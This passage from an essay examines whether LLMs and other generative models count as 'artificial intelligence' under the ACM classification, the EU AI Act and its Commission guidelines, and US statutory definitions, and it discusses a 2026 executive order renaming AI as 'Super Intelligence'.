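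An author with a paper on an LLM can choose labels from both headings. The paper belongs beside AI if it is classified by method and inside AI if it is classified by task, which is the same disagreement as the one between the mechanism test and the task test. The ACM doesn't have to resolve it because a paper can have several labels. A paper on diffusion models can also be labeled under computer graphics, another heading at the same level as AI.

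The ACM's classification tree fits Sebastian Raschka's view that machine learning and AI overlap better than it fits the usual diagram, which places machine learning entirely inside AI. It is still weak evidence that LLMs aren't AI, because giving machine learning its own category doesn't imply that it falls outside AI.

### The European Union gives up its list of techniques

Lawmakers have to choose a single label. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others, so a company needs to know whether its product is an "AI system."

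The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first tried to answer by listing methods. Its proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique from an annex, which could produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
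- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

This list would have settled most of the historical disputes by counting the systems on every side as AI. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was in the first group, MYCIN in the second, and IBM's speech recogniser and Deep Blue's search in the third. But the third group also covered a lot of ordinary software, such as a shop's program for forecasting next month's sales by fitting a straight line to last year's.

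In December 2022 the member states' governments, acting through the Council, dropped the statistical group to separate AI from simpler software. The definition in the final Act of 2024 doesn't list techniques. It closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised in November 2023.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may adapt after release. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers" from its input what output to produce, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. Those outputs must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

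### Why so much depends on "infers"

Most of this definition also fits software that few people would call AI. For example, a bank's program that refuses loans according to a fixed rule about income runs on a machine, has an objective, and produces decisions that affect people. It doesn't adapt, but the Act requires only that a system *may* adapt. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that needs people to supply its inputs is autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself.

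That leaves "infers" to separate the loan program from AI. The guidelines call inference an "indispensable condition". Inference has to mean more than deriving an output from an input, because the loan program does that too, so the guidelines also consider how developers built the system. According to the Act's recital 12, part of the explanatory text before its articles, developers can build a system that infers by having it learn from data how to achieve an objective or draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

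LLMs easily meet the EU's legal definition of AI. The guidelines give language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning, so next-token prediction, which critics cite as evidence that LLMs are not AI, is a reason to count them as AI under EU law. Their fixed weights don't affect this classification, although they counted against LLMs under Pei Wang's definition.

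The guidelines count images, video and music among the content that AI systems generate, though they don't mention diffusion models by name. They also accept training in which the correct answers come from the data itself. Diffusion models learn this way, since the software adds the noise that the model learns to remove. The guidelines give a similar example, an image recognition system that learns by predicting missing pixels.

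The Act classifies an LLM by itself as a "general-purpose AI model", which becomes part of an "AI system" only when developers add something such as a user interface. A company that trains a model has different duties from one that sells a chatbot built on it. Despite this distinction, lawmakers regarded both the model and the system as AI.

### What the guidelines leave out

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. Its help desk for the Act still distributes the July text, so the Commission seems not to have revised it in 2026. The table lists some of the examples, with the reasons the guidelines give.

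| Program | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled mail | Yes | Learns from examples |
| Language model that predicts the next token | Yes | Learns from unlabelled text |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | Draws conclusions from experts' encoded knowledge |
| Regression used in optimisation | No | Does only "basic data processing" |
| Learned model that speeds up a weather simulation | No | Only improves the simulation's efficiency |
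| Minimax chess program | No | Applies predefined rules |
| Forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | No | Performs no better than a basic statistical rule |

The "no" answers are less firm than they look, because the guidelines introduce the excluded systems with the words "may include" and warn against applying the definition mechanically. Many of the exclusions are also sensible, since people don't need a special law to protect them from a program that calculates last week's average temperature.

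The treatment of chess is harder to defend. MYCIN and a traditional chess program both apply knowledge that people wrote down. An expert supplied MYCIN's certainty factor of 0.6, and a programmer decided that a queen was worth nine pawns. If a program doesn't count as AI because people wrote all its rules, MYCIN shouldn't count either. If MYCIN counts because it combines its rules to reach diagnoses that nobody wrote down, a chess program does something similar when it evaluates a position that nobody has ever played. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, and minimax is a search method.

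Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program would apparently qualify as AI because it learned its weights from play, while a much stronger chess program with weights set by hand would not. This rule is consistent if AI means learning from data, but the Commission can't use it without also excluding MYCIN.

The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, but then refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which could not cope with anything as complicated as driving. These statements may both be true, since they might concern different programs, but a manufacturer gets little help in working out which kind of expert system it has.

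### Regression, and the argument from age

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a welfare office uses it to predict which claims are fraudulent. From past cases, the software might arrive at this score:

s = −3 + 0.8 × (number of late forms) + 1.4 × (1 if the claimant recently moved, otherwise 0)

It then turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

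A claimant with two late forms who hasn't moved gets a score of −1.4 and a probability of about 20%. One who has also moved gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. This is machine learning because the three numbers in the first formula come from data. A single unit in many neural networks performs the same calculation.

The guidelines say that systems for improving or approximating established optimisation methods fall outside the definition, and they mention "linear or logistic regression" in the same sentence. This could be misread as excluding the welfare office's program. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, notes that the passage is about optimisation, and that a later paragraph distinguishes making a system run more efficiently from adjusting the model by which it makes decisions.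 A regression that helps decide who receives public assistance does the second, so ICCL argues that the Act covers it.

This is the better reading because it fits both the heading of the passage and the purpose of the Act. Under it, the same formula can count as AI in a welfare office but not inside a program that speeds up other calculations. None of the four tests in common use would give that result, which makes sense only if the aim is to find programs that need regulating.

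ICCL also sees a contradiction in how the guidelines exclude optimisation systems. According to recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of these to be enough. Yet the guidelines say that the excluded systems can infer and still don't go beyond basic data processing. The Commission could reply that some inference is too slight to count, and the guidelines do refer to systems that infer only "in a narrow manner". But the recital doesn't specify how much is enough.

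The other complaint is about the Commission's reasons. According to the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this "bizarre" and says a system's age should be irrelevant.

The argument from age fails as a claim about what a program does. Statistical spam filters have been in use since the 1990s, and the guidelines include them. Early medical expert systems are even older. By the same argument, today's chatbots would stop counting as AI after enough years of ordinary use, even if they worked the same way, which is the AI effect written into administrative guidance. The argument is more reasonable as a point about regulation, because if banks have used a method for fifty years, supervisors probably understand its faults and other laws may already cover them.

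The Commission's guidelines exclude any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this means that if the welfare office bought a large neural network that predicted fraud no better than the average rate does, the network would be too inaccurate to count as an AI system, and the Act's protections wouldn't apply to the people it misjudged. The Commission surely didn't intend this, since its examples are simple averages that forecasters use as a baseline.

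ICCL published its criticism on 7 February 2025, a day after the guidelines appeared. The July version kept every phrase that ICCL had criticized. The damage is limited because the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A court could decide that the Act covers logistic regression or a chess program, even if the Commission disagrees. Being covered may also matter little in practice, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act.

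### The American definitions

The main US definition dates from a law that took effect on 1 January 2021. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It adds that AI systems use inputs to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to suggest options.

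The first sentence comes almost word for word from the OECD's original 2019 definition, and the EU's definition follows the 2023 version, so the differences between them mostly come from the OECD's revisions. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, allowed for objectives that nobody had stated, and introduced the verb "infers".

Without that verb, the American definition does even less to exclude ordinary software. A thermostat meets the first sentence, since a person sets the temperature and the device decides whether to heat the room. The second sentence probably excludes it, because a thermostat doesn't build a model of anything. But that sentence also makes it hard to count MYCIN as AI, since its model came from interviews with doctors rather than automated analysis.

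LLMs fit the American wording well enough, because they predict tokens and people use their answers to make decisions. Image generators fit it less well, because a picture of three people in a garden isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A lawyer could argue that they qualify because the network does predict the noise at each step, but legislators probably didn't have that in mind in 2020.

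Congress had already adopted another definition in a 2018 defence act, and it is still in use. It has five alternatives, including a system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks as an example, and a system "designed to act rationally". These are close to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's four kinds of definition, all of which Congress kept, although Russell and Norvig chose only one. Because the 2018 act names neural networks, an image diffusion model meets this definition much more easily.

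### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump changed the government's name for AI without changing what the name covers. Under Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

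The order justifies the change by claiming that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But it defines Super Intelligence as whatever the 2021 law already counted as artificial intelligence, so an agency that follows the order should also use the term for much simpler programs, such as its spam filter.

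The new name was also already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Calling a system superintelligent is a stronger claim than calling it AGI, and a much stronger one than calling it AI. The order conflates the strongest of these claims with the weakest.

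A new legal definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose wording to the president, along with possible changes to the definition of AI in existing law, which only Congress can make. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an online tracker, calculated the deadline as 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to send the text to the president but did not require anyone to publish it.

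Agencies have mostly complied, but slowly and unevenly. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's website AI.gov and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles while leaving legal language and historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Yet Giella found "AI" four times on a State Department page about its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". Six of the 12 projects that the Department of Energy announced to advance Super Intelligence in science had "AI" in their names.

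Officials outside the federal executive have openly resisted the order. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would not use "SI" except for a leading LLM that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. He defended the older meaning of the word and assumed that an LLM could be AI without being superintelligent.

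### What a legal definition can show

The AI Act's definition determines which programs the law regulates. It is like the EU law that counts carrots as fruit to determine which jars may carry the word "jam", which is not a claim about botany. Lawmakers had to consider which programs might harm people, which ones other laws already covered, and how many companies they could supervise. Those are good reasons for drawing a line in a particular place, but they aren't evidence about the programs on either side of it. A learned model of clouds falls outside the guidelines' definition because it only speeds up a weather simulation, yet it may be the same kind of neural network as one that falls inside.

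Article 3(1) is therefore not a good basis for arguing that LLMs are AI, nor is the Commission's remark about minimax a good basis for arguing that Deep Blue was not.

Legal definitions are much better evidence of how people use the term "artificial intelligence". Lawmakers generally want the people who must obey a law to recognise its terms, so they start from ordinary usage and depart from it when they have a reason. The Commission was looking for things to exclude and had many opportunities to exclude generative models. Instead, it considered language models such a clear case that it used them to explain machine learning.

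The agreement among official texts is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the American and European definitions share a source. Better evidence arguably comes from the Super Intelligence order. Trump, Newsom and Lieu disagree about what to call these systems, but all three accept that people have been calling them "artificial intelligence". If the public eventually adopts the new name, the usage test will have to change with it, even though the renaming won't have changed what LLMs can do.
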